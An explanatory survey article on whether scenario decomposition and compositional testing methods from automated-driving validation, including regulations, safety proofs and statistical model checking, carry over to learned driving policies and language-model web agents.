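# Do scenario-decomposition and coverage-reduction methods from automotive testing work for learned AI agents?

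## Testing driving software in simulation, and what changes when it is learned

Scenario-based testing checks the software that drives an automated vehicle. Engineers put the vehicle into short, chosen traffic situations, such as a merge or a crossing, and record whether it handles each one. Most of these tests run in a simulator. There are far more possible situations than anyone can run, so much of the research is about how to infer, from the tests a vehicle has passed, which other situations can be counted as passed.

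Testers judge driving software from a sample of situations, then infer how it will behave in the rest. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more exact answers to when this inference is justified, but reports that most of the autopilots (complete driving software systems) it examined lack the properties the answer depends on. The inference is harder to justify for trained software than for hand-written software. The same difficulty arises for game-playing programs and agents built on language models, which people judge in the same way.

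### Why the tests run in simulators

Li and colleagues rank three places to test an automated vehicle by how much the tester controls. On a public road, the tester chooses the route but not the traffic. On a closed course, the tester can also direct the other vehicles. In a simulator, the tester sets everything, including the map, the weather and the exact position of each car, and can run the same situation again.

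*SafePlanner* (2026) cites the cost and danger of road tests as reasons to prefer simulation, and *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) adds that a simulator lets engineers examine rare and critical situations safely. Demonstrating safety statistically on the road would take an impractical distance. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) call distance-based testing infeasible from SAE Level 3 upward, where the system drives instead of a person, at least under set conditions.

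A simulated result is only as reliable as the simulator. Neurohr and colleagues point out that a search for dangerous situations can find only those dangers that its chosen parameters influence and that the simulator computes accurately. Li and colleagues note that autopilots in simulators sometimes have unrealistic acceleration rates or restricted speed ranges, and a tester who overlooks this can misjudge how they handle a hard situation.

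### Test cases, scenarios and oracles

The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues define a test case as the ego vehicle's starting state and a fixed course of events around it, written (q₀, s₀, …, sₙ). Here q₀ is the ego vehicle's initial position and speed, and each s is the state of the surrounding traffic at one time step. The autopilot's driving produces a sequence of ego states q₀, …, qₙ. A scenario combines these ego states with the traffic states from the test case.

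Neurohr and colleagues, following the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448, define a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria. Li and colleagues' definition is more useful for inference because it separates what the tester chose from what the car did.

An oracle is the program or rule that determines whether a finished scenario passes or fails. The simplest oracle checks for collisions. A car that never moves will usually pass that check, so a useful oracle also checks whether the car reached its goal and obeyed the traffic rules. Li and colleagues found that most test methods check no traffic rules, or only easy ones such as stopping at a red light. Checking who had priority at a junction is harder because it requires information about what the lanes and signs on the map mean, which simulators such as Carla and LGSVL often do not provide.

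A verdict also requires some agreement on what the car should be able to handle. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is designed to handle, such as types of road, weather, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic. Li and colleagues test only nominal conditions within that domain, where the vehicle has no defects and other road users obey the law. If the ego vehicle has priority and another car runs a stop sign and hits its side, an oracle that checks only for collisions returns "fail", even though the crash is poor evidence against the autopilot.

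### One merge at three levels of detail

Engineers describe a situation at several levels of precision, and here "scenario" means the description of a situation, whether or not anyone has run it. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish three. (*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* counts a fourth, the abstract scenario.) A merge onto a main road shows the difference:

- A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary language. The ego vehicle comes from a side road with a yield sign and joins a main road, on which another car is approaching.
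- A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each a range. The ego vehicle starts 10 to 60 m from the merge point at 5 to 15 m/s; the arriving car starts 10 to 150 m from it at 8 to 16 m/s.
- A concrete scenario assigns one value to each parameter. The ego vehicle starts at 20 m and 8 m/s, the arriving car at 35 m and 14 m/s.

A concrete scenario of this kind, with the arriving car's movement fixed, is a test case as Li and colleagues use the term. Even in this small example, twenty values for each of the four parameters give 160,000 test cases, and any such grid can still miss failures between its points.

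Most of those combinations test very little. Li and colleagues show why by imagining an ego vehicle that ignores the other car and simply holds its speed. Let xₑ and vₑ be its distance from the merge point and its speed, let xₐ and vₐ be the same for the arriving car, and let the danger zone extend d metres to either side of the merge point. The two cars can collide only if

|xₑ/vₑ − xₐ/vₐ| ≤ d/vₑ + d/vₐ.

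In the concrete scenario above with d = 5 m, both cars reach the merge point after 2.5 seconds, and the careless driver crashes. If the arriving car starts at 60 m instead, it gets there after 4.3 seconds. The 1.8-second difference exceeds the limit of about 1.0 second, so the careless driver passes the test. With the other three values unchanged, only starting positions between roughly 21 and 49 m expose the fault. A tester who drew the arriving car's starting position at random from the 10 to 150 m range would pass this driver about four times in five.

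Li and colleagues call such a result a false acceptance. To prevent it, they use only test cases in which the ego vehicle fails unless it changes its speed.

### Scenario testing in rules and standards

*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) dates the turn to scenario-based testing to 2017 and its formalisation in the PEGASUS research project to 2019. Standards bodies took up the approach. *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023) reports that ISO/PAS 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), calls for tests of all relevant scenarios, especially the critical ones. ISO 34502, from 2022, is devoted entirely to a scenario-based framework for safety evaluation, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous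 Vehicles, Part I* (2026) still cites that edition.

European Union law requires scenario testing for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle model, for their driving systems. It contains a minimum set of traffic scenarios, including lane changes, turning and crossing, motorway entry and emergency manoeuvres. Some include numerical limits. For example, when an automated vehicle merges, traffic with priority should not have to slow down. If it does, the gap must be large enough for a driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s².

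For vehicles that cut in ahead, the Commission also calculates which cut-ins the automated vehicle must handle and which it need not. The calculation assumes braking at 6 m/s² after short delays, for a vehicle whose passengers are all seated and belted. Such a vehicle closing on the other car at 60 km/h must avoid a collision whenever that car enters its lane more than 1.64 seconds before impact.

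Manufacturers have to generate further scenarios themselves, from expert knowledge or recorded data, and justify the parameter values they choose. The Commission's heading for this step is "Logical to concrete scenarios". In the regulation, critical scenarios include rare and unexpected conditions such as heavy rain, whereas Li and colleagues define a critical test case as the hardest of its kind for which a safe response still exists. Heavy rain on an empty road can therefore be critical under the regulation but easy by Li and colleagues' measure.

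The regulation remains in force, but the European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Since 2022, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type per year under a small-series scheme. The amendment prepares to end that limit, beginning with automated valet parking, and adds test scenarios for such parking systems. In one scenario, the car under test must give way to another vehicle that reaches a junction or merging area at about the same moment.

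In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first worldwide regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and prove that their virtual test tools are credible. Their vehicles will have to at least match a competent human driver. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month.

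Under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the main text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted only after six months, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. It is therefore not in force in early December 2026, and cannot be before the end of January 2027. A companion text, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, depends on national action. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, each signatory is expected to start its own process to bring all or part of such a text into national rules.

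Practice inside companies is less settled than this list of documents suggests. Song and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven companies in Sweden and concluded that no single method for finding critical scenarios is enough.

### Hand-written rules and trained networks

A modular autopilot is a chain of separate parts. Perception turns signals from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A planner chooses a manoeuvre and a trajectory, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. The planner contains a rule for the merge, which might compare the arriving car's time to the merge point with the ego vehicle's and trigger a stop if the margin is under two seconds.

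An engineer can find and read that line, then write one test with a margin of 1.9 seconds and another with 2.1. Software testers track this with branch coverage, the share of a program's if-then alternatives that the tests have executed.

In an end-to-end autopilot, a trained network turns sensor data into a trajectory or directly into control commands. The network has no explicit rule structure, meaning that no line of its code states when to yield or sets, for example, a two-second margin for merging. How the car merges depends on a very large number of weights adjusted in training. The code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a typical network runs the same ones in the same order on an empty road as at a busy merge. Processing a single camera frame can therefore execute practically all of the code. Branch coverage is then close to complete after one test, so it doesn't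 show whether merging has been tested.

Real systems mix the two designs. Modular autopilots commonly use trained networks for perception, which already complicates scenario testing. Testers often assume smoothness, meaning that a slight change in a situation's parameters leads to a slight change in behaviour, so they apply one test result to similar situations. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that smoothness can be assumed for machine-learned perception, because a minor change in the input can cause a misclassification.

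Learned drivers are also in use on public roads. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* describes self-driving cars operating in a growing number of cities. Not all of them are end-to-end systems, but Tesla has shipped an end-to-end network to customers since early 2024, as driver assistance that a human must supervise.

A tester can still apply the automotive method to a network, because the method looks only at what the car does. That is a large part of its appeal for learned systems. But the method relies on regularities in the car's behaviour. A tester who reads the rule "go if the margin exceeds two seconds" has a reason to expect that a car which goes at 2.5 seconds will also go at 4. A network has no such rule to read, so the reason has to come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how the design of an end-to-end system could guarantee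 such regularity.

### Three shortcuts and what they assume

The automotive method saves tests in three ways, each of which requires something of the system under test.

Testers cut a long drive into short standard situations and test each one separately. This works only if the autopilot handles a merge in the simulator as it would handle the same merge forty minutes into a journey, regardless of the traffic before it or the road after it. Testers also assume that all road layouts can be built from a finite set of basic ones.

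Within each situation, testers run only the hardest case that can still be passed, and infer that the car would pass the easier ones. This inference requires a property Li and colleagues call rationality, which means that a system that passes a test also passes every easier test of the same kind. For example, if a rational autopilot merges safely ahead of a car 40 m away, it would also do so with the car 60 m away and everything else unchanged.

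Testers also count one successful run as a pass for every state along its path. If the run began 20 m before the merge point, they count the test as passed from 15 m and 10 m too, at the speeds the car had there. This requires determinacy, meaning that a system restarted from a state it passed through continues as it did the first time. Li and colleagues argue that most test methods assume rationality and determinacy, although most of the eight modular and end-to-end autopilots they tested lacked them.

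## Splitting a long drive into short standard situations

A car that leaves a side street, joins a main road, overtakes a lorry and crosses a junction with traffic lights may meet dozens of other vehicles on the way. Critical configuration testing (CCTest), the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), treats that drive as a series of short, separate situations with at most three vehicles in each. The paper compares CCTest with the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark that sends an autopilot along a fixed route among 100 to 200 background vehicles.

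Discarding almost all of that traffic needs a justification. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) gives the fullest one, although it is about building an autopilot rather than testing one.

### Three grounds for the cut

Bozga and Sifakis observe that traffic rules depend on the type of road. A yield sign, for example, matters only at its junction. Road networks consist of a finite number of patterns (types of road and junction, with their signs and lights), so a driver needs only a finite number of policies, one for each pattern. Bozga and Sifakis call this locality of context. It lets testers list the layouts they need instead of waiting for random routes to reach them. Carla's ten built-in maps contain only two roundabouts, as Li and colleagues point out, so a randomly chosen route will seldom include one.

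Locality of knowledge means that a driver acts only on what is visible. Bozga and Sifakis describe visibility by how far the ego vehicle can see along its own route and how far it can see up each road that meets that route. Beyond those distances, they assume the worst case. If a hedge hides the main road beyond 40 m, the controller behaves as if a car were 40 m away and approaching at the speed limit. It also behaves as if there were an obstacle at the far end of its forward view. Poor visibility therefore only shortens the distances in existing types of situation, without adding new types.

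The remaining ground is rights-based responsibility. Traffic rules give each vehicle a stretch of its route in which it must drive safely, and it may rely on the others to do the same in theirs. The ego vehicle must avoid the car directly ahead, but that car's driver is responsible for avoiding whatever lies beyond it. Likewise, if two cars approach on the main road, the one behind must avoid hitting the one in front.

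### From a route to three types of situation

At any moment, the ego vehicle's surroundings then consist of the obstacles ahead on its route and at most one arriving vehicle per joining road. Bozga and Sifakis sort these surroundings into three types:

- In a road situation, there is no junction within the forward view. The ego vehicle follows the road behind whatever is ahead.
- In a merging situation, its route joins a road or lane whose traffic has priority. Lane changes belong here.
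- In a crossing situation, its route crosses a junction that other vehicles can enter, under traffic lights, a yield sign or stop signs.

Overtaking needs no separate type because it consists of two merges with a stretch of road between them. The drive at the start of this section becomes the sequence road, merge, road, merge, road, merge, road, crossing, road.

Vehicles beyond the nearest one ahead can also be left out, which leaves the ego vehicle, one arriving vehicle and one front vehicle. At traffic lights, CCTest drops the arriving vehicle too. An all-way stop can't be reduced this far, because the ego vehicle may go only if it stopped before the others, so Bozga and Sifakis' controller has to check every entrance. CCTest leaves out all-way stops and tests four set-ups: a merge with a yield sign, a lane change, a crossing with a yield sign and a crossing with traffic lights. Each can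 be described with only a few distances and speeds, so a tester can calculate the hardest version that a car can still pass.

When a drive is split into short situations, Bozga and Sifakis treat whether safe parts make a safe whole as a separate question from whether the parts cover everything a driver will meet. They prove a theorem only for the first question. For coverage, they analyze how a vehicle's view changes as it moves, and they list U-turns and parking as operations still to be added.

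Their model also leaves out the width of the road. The controller sets only the speed, and they assume the curve of the road determines the steering. This is a real gap for end-to-end autopilots, since Li and colleagues saw such systems leave the road or deviate from their given route.

### What Bozga and Sifakis proved

The proof depends on the idea of free space. A vehicle's free space is the stretch of its own route from its current position p to a limit π. The limit is the nearest of several points: the obstacle that the vehicle is following, the point where it could stop if it were now driving at the speed limit, and similar points for lower speed limits further ahead. Let B(v) be the distance the vehicle needs to brake from speed v to a standstill. The controller must keep

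p + B(v) ≤ π

at every step, so that the vehicle can always stop inside its free space. With constant braking at 3.4 m/s², a rate Bozga and Sifakis use in an example, B(v) is about 28 m at 50 km/h. A car at that speed must stay at least 28 m behind the vehicle ahead, as if that vehicle were a wall.

At merges and crossings, the controller works in two phases. In the caution phase, the free space ends at the sign or the light, so the ego vehicle can always stop there. The progress phase begins only after a clearance check. At a yield sign, the controller predicts how long the ego vehicle will take to clear the merge and assumes that the arriving car drives at the speed limit throughout. If the arriving car would still have room to brake, the ego vehicle may go, and its free space then extends through the junction to the next vehicle ahead.

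The proof then uses induction over time steps. Traffic is defined as safe if every vehicle satisfies the inequality and any vehicle in its progress phase also satisfies the safety condition for its junction. Bozga and Sifakis show that in safe traffic no two free spaces overlap. During the next step each vehicle moves only within its own free space, so no two can collide. They also show that no vehicle cuts into the space another needs for braking, so the traffic is still safe when the step ends. So traffic that starts safe stays safe for any number of vehicles, with no collisions and no breaches of the traffic rules in the model.

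It needs a good deal in return:

- A separate perception module supplies a correct map of the surroundings, with the positions and speeds of the obstacles.
- Every vehicle on the road runs these controllers, not just the ego vehicle.
- The controller knows the car's braking distances, and the car carries out speed commands as specified.
- Junctions and merges are far enough apart that the ego vehicle never has two of them in view at once.
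- The farthest point the vehicle can see never moves backwards, and a vehicle at the entrance to a junction can see all of it.
- Speed limit signs are well separated, and limits never rise on the approach to a junction.
- The controller acts often enough. For a lowest speed limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 m/s², that means at least every 200 milliseconds.

Bozga and Sifakis call the last four of these mild. They may be mild on the motorway, but a city has many junctions within sight of each other, and fog or a lorry blocking the view brings the farthest visible point closer.

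### Why the theorem does not cover every controller

According to the theorem, safe driving in each type of situation implies safe driving on any route. The induction uses a statement about what the controller will do next in every safe state, which Bozga and Sifakis have because they wrote the controller to satisfy it. Tests of a learned network provide a much weaker premise, since a tester who has watched 500 safe merges knows only what the network did in those 500 runs. Passing tests of the merge and the crossing therefore doesn't establish that the whole drive is safe. Bozga and Sifakis's controller also relies on two functions, one for the car's braking distance from any speed and one for how much the car can change its speed in a single time step. They call these functions and their properties a kind of contract between the autopilot and the system that controls the brakes and steering.

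The proof also requires the controller to do more than keep a safe braking distance. Once the controller has judged a gap large enough, it has to cross at least as fast as it predicted, because the clearance check is based on the predicted crossing time. The proof would not hold for a driver who always keeps enough room to brake but hesitates halfway through the merge.

Splitting a drive is also harder when the agent has memory. When the type of situation changes, Bozga and Sifakis' autopilot initialises the policy for the new type. At a merge or crossing it also resets the clearance decision to "not yet", so permission to go does not carry over from the last junction. A network that keeps a memory of earlier camera frames has no such reset unless its engineers build one, so its behaviour at a merge could depend on the crossing before it.

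In principle, the same induction would work for a learned system if someone proved that its network met the same conditions in every safe state. However, Bozga and Sifakis write that end-to-end AI cannot provide the necessary guarantees. They present their own design as a rule-based alternative, which they had yet to implement and validate in a simulator.

CCTest therefore splits drives in the same way, but without the guarantee. The autopilots it tests were not built to meet the conditions of the proof, so for them it is an assumption that safety in each situation makes the whole drive safe. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Wang, Sifakis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, makes this assumption explicit. It says that a vehicle's behaviour at one junction has little influence on its behaviour at later ones, and gives this as the reason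 for testing junctions separately. The assumption is plausible for a planner that works from the current list of objects. For a neural network, a tester could check it by running the same merge from a fresh start and again after several minutes of driving.

### Splitting the system instead of the route

In 2019, Christian Amersbach and Hermann Winner proposed a different approach, functional decomposition, which divides the driving system into layers for taking in information, interpreting the situation, deciding and acting. Testers examine each layer separately and vary only the conditions that affect it. Fog, for example, affects the layer that detects other cars much more than the layer that decides whether to merge, provided the second layer receives a correct list of cars. Testing these layers separately means testers don't have to test every merge in every kind of fog.

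This approach requires a tester to have access between the layers. In a modular autopilot, the tester can give the planner an invented list of objects and check the resulting plan. This isn't possible with MILE, one of the four end-to-end autopilots in the CCTest evaluation, because its network turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. In the other three (Transfuser, InterFuser and LMDrive), the network produces a trajectory, which a conventional controller then follows. A tester can examine the controller separately, but it is the easy part of the system. InterFuser also has a hand-designed safety module that adjusts the trajectory's speed to nearby vehicles and obstacles, which a tester can also examine.

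Splitting the route is more practical for a trained network because it doesn't require opening the network up. But it reduces the testing needed only if the network's behavior doesn't depend on anything the tester has left out.

### When surroundings that should not matter do matter

Li and colleagues tested this with LMDrive, which combines camera and lidar data in a language model that can process images. They placed the ego vehicle at the entrance to a merge, with one approaching car 35 m from the merge point. LMDrive merged ahead of it. They then added a second car behind the first, 45 m from the merge point. This time LMDrive waited until both cars had passed.

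Under the decomposition's rules, the second car is irrelevant. The gap in front of the first car is the same size as before, so a merge that was safe without the second car is still safe with it. LMDrive's caution is defensible, because a merging car may force the first car to brake, and the second may then hit it. A considerate human might wait for the same reason. But rights-based responsibility assigns that risk to the second car's driver, and the test method depends on the autopilot dividing risks the same way. A tester who had seen only the one-car run would have predicted the wrong decision for the run with two cars.

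This result shows that a test with three vehicles can't simply replace a test of the same merge in heavier traffic. But the autopilot's decision changed to waiting, which is safe but slow, and the result comes from a single pair of runs with one autopilot, whose top speed is only 6.5 m/s (about 23 km/h). It therefore doesn't show how often extra traffic changes a learned driver's decision, or whether it ever turns a safe wait into an unsafe merge.

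Li, Wang and colleagues group tests that differ only by rotation. Suppose one vehicle waits at each entrance to a junction and all entrances have the same rules, as at an all-way stop. Rotating the whole arrangement by one entrance then changes nothing that should matter to a driver. At a three-way junction, each of the three vehicles can take two exits, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and rotation reduces them to four groups. At a four-way junction there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, which by the same count form 24 groups.

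If the autopilot respects the symmetry, testing one combination from each group is enough. Li, Wang and colleagues instead use metamorphic testing, running several combinations from the same group and comparing the verdicts. If two runs that should agree don't, there is a fault, even if nobody has worked out the correct behaviour.

Li and colleagues report that autopilots can fail this check, passing a test and then failing it after the tester rotates the vehicles on the map, with all relative distances and speeds unchanged. The evidence they cite comes from the group's 2024 tests of four modular autopilots, so a hand-written planner does not prevent this failure. An end-to-end network has further reasons to fail, because its cameras also record the direction of the sunlight and the buildings behind the approaching car, and both change when the layout is rotated. If an autopilot behaves differently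 after the rotation, the tester has to test all 81 combinations instead of 24.

The same premise can also show that many failures on a long list are duplicates. The tool DoppelTest generates traffic in which every vehicle runs its own copy of the software under test. Its developers reason that at least one copy must then be responsible for any violation. Of the 330 scenarios it generated, 52 ended in accidents. According to Li and colleagues, only four of those accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with different surrounding objects that had no bearing on how the ego vehicle should drive. Judging either the software or the tool by the number of accidents would therefore overstate the variety of failures thirteenfold.

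The comparison covers only scenarios that ended in accidents, so those 48 repeats do not confirm that irrelevant objects leave behaviour unchanged. If an extra parked car had led the software to brake and avoid the crash, that run would not be among the 52.

Removing duplicates is also riskier with a learned driver. Two LMDrive merges that differ only in the presence of the car at 45 m are duplicates by the traffic rules, but they end differently. If the added car had caused a crash instead of a wait, a tester who deleted the "repeat" would have lost the only record of the fault. It is safer to rerun each supposed repeat without the extra objects and combine the two records only if the driver behaves the same way.

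## Putting sub-task results back together for learned agents

Suppose a tester splits a drive into ten situations, and the autopilot passes each one in 99% of runs. Multiplying the ten rates gives an estimated pass rate of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, for the whole drive. Whether that estimate is valid depends on the state in which each test started.

### The entry-state condition

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) work out the condition for agents that learn by trial and error from a reward. They build an agent from several trained policies, one per sub-task. Each sub-task has a set of entry states in which its policy may start, a set of exit states that count as success, and a time limit.

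A sub-task meets a success rate p only if its policy reaches an exit state in time with probability at least p from every entry state. One sub-task can follow another if every exit state of the earlier one is an entry state of the later one. A tester must therefore test each sub-task from every state in which the previous one can leave the agent.

If each of k sub-tasks then succeeds with probability at least 1−ε from all its entry states,

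P(whole task succeeds) ≥ (1−ε)ᵏ.

The proof is by induction on the number of sub-tasks. Suppose the agent completes the first j sub-tasks with probability at least (1−ε)ʲ. When it does, it ends in an exit state of sub-task j, which is also an entry state of the next sub-task. From any entry state, the agent completes that next sub-task with probability at least 1−ε, so it completes the first j+1 sub-tasks with probability at least (1−ε)ʲ⁺¹. Bozga and Sifakis' proof for driving has a similar structure, with certainty in place of probability.

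The sub-tasks don't have to be statistically independent. A bad merge may well make a bad crossing more likely, but the worst-case rate already accounts for that. However, the proof assumes that each policy acts only on what it has observed since its own sub-task began, which isn't true of an agent that carries memory from one sub-task to the next.

Long tasks need each sub-task to be very reliable. For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each sub-task must succeed about 99.5% of the time if there are ten, and about 99.95% if there are a hundred.

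### How the bound fails

Testers usually report the average success rate over starting states, but the bound uses the worst case. A policy that always succeeds from 99% of its starting states and always fails from the other 1% has an average success rate of 0.99. If the sub-task before it always ends in that 1%, the whole task never succeeds.

A less extreme mismatch can also make the whole drive much less likely to succeed. Suppose ten sub-tasks each succeed 99% of the time from the states the tester tried. But in one hand-over out of five, the car arrives in a state outside that range, perhaps faster than in any test, and the next sub-task succeeds only 60% of the time. Each of the nine later sub-tasks then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912, and the whole drive succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.912⁹, or about 0.43, even though all ten test reports are accurate.

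*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can grasp a bottle in a way that is fine for fetching it but unsuitable for pouring from it. The robot passes the fetching test, and it also passes the pouring test if that test starts from a good grasp.

### Training policies to meet a contract

Neary and colleagues tested their method in a labyrinth of rooms, some containing lava that ends the attempt. The agent had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.95, although each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. Each small neural network learned to get through one room, and an optimiser calculated the success rate each network needed for the overall probability to reach 0.95.

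The shortest route went through the lava rooms and used four networks. One of them needed a success rate of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 after its limit of 500,000 training steps. The optimiser then switched to a longer route around the lava, using five networks that each needed a success rate of about 0.99 (0.99⁵ is about 0.95). All five reached it, and the success rate of the whole system passed 0.95. Throughout training, the predicted success rate stayed close to the measured one.

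A single network trained on the whole labyrinth needed about 30 million steps, compared with under two million for the divided system. Neary and colleagues say this comparison is unfair because they gave their method the start and end of each sub-task in advance.

The more relevant result for testing comes from four further labyrinths built from the same six rooms, in which the agent rolls a ball under simulated physics. To count as ready for the next sub-task, the ball had to be within 0.5 m of a set point and moving at no more than 0.5 m/s. By the fourth labyrinth, the agent already had every network it needed, and the method calculated that the agent would meet the 0.95 requirement without running it there. Scenario testers hope to do the same, using tests of a new route's parts to judge the whole route.

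The weak point is how Neary and colleagues measured the parts. In the grid version of the labyrinth, they ran each network 300 times from randomly chosen entry states and used its success rate to estimate its worst case. Even 300 successes out of 300 would only support an average rate above 99%, at 95% confidence, and would give little information about a rare bad entry state. They call such estimates rough, especially for the ball, which has infinitely many entry states.

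### Proving the hand-overs for a small racing car

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, replace the sampling with proof. Their system is a simulation model of an F1/10 car, a small autonomous racer that steers by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. Its tracks consist of five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree turns to either side and sharper 120-degree turns to either side. Each kind has a pre-region, a set of positions, speeds and headings in which the car may enter, and a post-region in which it must leave. Two statements need proof:

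- From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without touching a wall.
- Every state in a post-region leads into the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

Together these imply that the car safely completes any track made of the five segments, in any order. Since each part succeeds with certainty, ε is zero and the guarantee doesn't weaken as the track gets longer.

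Another network uses the lidar readings to predict which segment the car is in. The prediction can be wrong, because a sharp turn looks like a straight until the corner comes within the lidar's 5 m range. The proof therefore has to cover what the car does after a wrong prediction.

Ivanov and colleagues also had to train the car to leave each segment in a state that suited the next, so they rewarded it for returning to the middle of the track after most turns. They still needed three or four attempts with different rewards before a controller passed verification. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a controller for a simpler grid model of such a car. This controller finishes each segment with exactly the heading the next one needs, so it can drive any sequence of segments, provided its perception makes no mistakes.

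These proofs are feasible because the systems are small. Ivanov and colleagues used 21 lidar beams instead of the real sensor's 1,081 because verification gets exponentially harder as beams are added. Their lidar-based controllers had two layers of 64 neurons, the throttle was constant and there were no other cars. An end-to-end autopilot that drives through traffic using cameras is far too complex for such proofs.

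### Measuring where each stage begins

For larger systems, a tester can run the first stage many times, record the states it ends in, and start the next stage from those states. Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications*, do this with one simulated car following another. The follower must stay 5 to 15 m from the leader while the leader drives to a junction and then turns left or right or goes straight.

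The follower passed every run of the approach. Starting from the states in which those runs ended, it passed 91% of left turns, 90% of straight crossings and 88% of right turns. Together, these results give a composed estimate of 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.90 for the whole trip, compared with 0.88 from complete runs. With two obstacle stages added at the start, the composed estimate was 0.73 and complete runs gave 0.69, although they reached their limit of 100 simulations before their estimate settled. In the original set-up, the composed method needed about a quarter as many simulator steps as complete runs, because it ran the approach once for all three continuations.

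This relaxes the entry-state condition, because the next stage only has to succeed often enough from the mixture of hand-over states that actually occurs, rather than from every possible one. The result holds only for that mixture, so a software update that changes how the car approaches the junction also invalidates the junction results. The evidence for learned drivers is also indirect, since both cars used standard image processing and a conventional controller.

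Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, extend the approach to a trained network, the built-in expert driver of the MetaDrive simulator. They test the driver on each road segment separately, from that segment's own range of starting states, then reweight the runs. If a certain speed is twice as common when the car enters a segment from the previous one as it was in the tests, runs that began at that speed count double. This lets them reuse the same runs for any sequence of segments. To check rules that span several segments, such as a ban on nearly stopping more than once, they also track what has already happened.

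Pomalapally and colleagues compared composed estimates with complete runs for seven routes and four rules, 28 pairs in all. The two differed by about 4 percentage points on average. The largest difference was 11.6 points, on a route with segments in random order, where the composed estimate was 42.6% and the complete runs gave 31.0%. The researchers attribute this to the hand-over. Reweighting can correct for speeds that were rare in the tests, but not for speeds that never occurred.

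Testing in parts also made this driver look slightly better behaved than it was. Two of the rules forbid a kind of bad driving, and five of the routes have a fixed order of segments. In nine of the ten combinations of these rules and routes, the composed estimate was higher than the result from the complete runs, and in the tenth the two were practically equal.

In 15 minutes, the composed method produced on average 14.6 times as many runs as complete simulation. When Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same total computing time, the methods were equally accurate. The composed method is faster because it runs segments in parallel and reuses them, so a tester with only one route to check gains little.

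### Splitting a scene by vehicle

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) divides a driving situation by its participants. In its example, the ego vehicle turns left onto a road with four other cars. Each car has 900 possible states in the paper's model. A computer can work through the 810,000 combinations for a pair of cars, but not the roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ for all five.

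They therefore solve four small problems, each with the ego vehicle and one other car. Working backwards from collisions, they calculate the probability vᵢ of a crash from every state of each pair. They then estimate the probability for the full scene as

ṽ(s) = w₀(s)·v_base(s) + Σ wᵢ(s)·vᵢ(s⁽ⁱ⁾),

where s⁽ⁱ⁾ is the part of the scene s that involves car i. The weights w depend on the scene, and v_base is a correction for whatever the pairs miss. A network learns both from simulations with all five cars.

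Simulations steered by this estimate ended in a crash 22.2% of the time, compared with 0.11% when the other cars behaved with their normal randomness. In one crash, a car signalled a turn but drove straight, and the ego vehicle pulled out in front of it.

Full-scene training is the important step here, which Corso and colleagues include because interactions among several cars make the pairwise results inaccurate. LMDrive, for example, merged ahead of one car but waited when a second car followed the first. The method is also built to find failures, and four safe pairs would not establish that the five-car scene is safe. Corso and colleagues' ego vehicle followed hand-written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well the pairs would predict a learned driver's crashes.

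### Web tasks joined by "and then"

For an agent built on a language model, the entry state includes the text it has been given as well as the web page or files it is working on. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters. It combined simple simulated web tasks that agents could already do, such as ticking boxes, entering a password or closing a dialog, into longer tasks with two to eight parts. The resulting benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 of these longer tasks. The instructions are the original ones linked by "and then", and an agent succeeds only if it completes every part.

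| Agents | Single tasks | Joined tasks | Joined tasks, instructions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples (average of three methods) | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the single tasks (average) | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |

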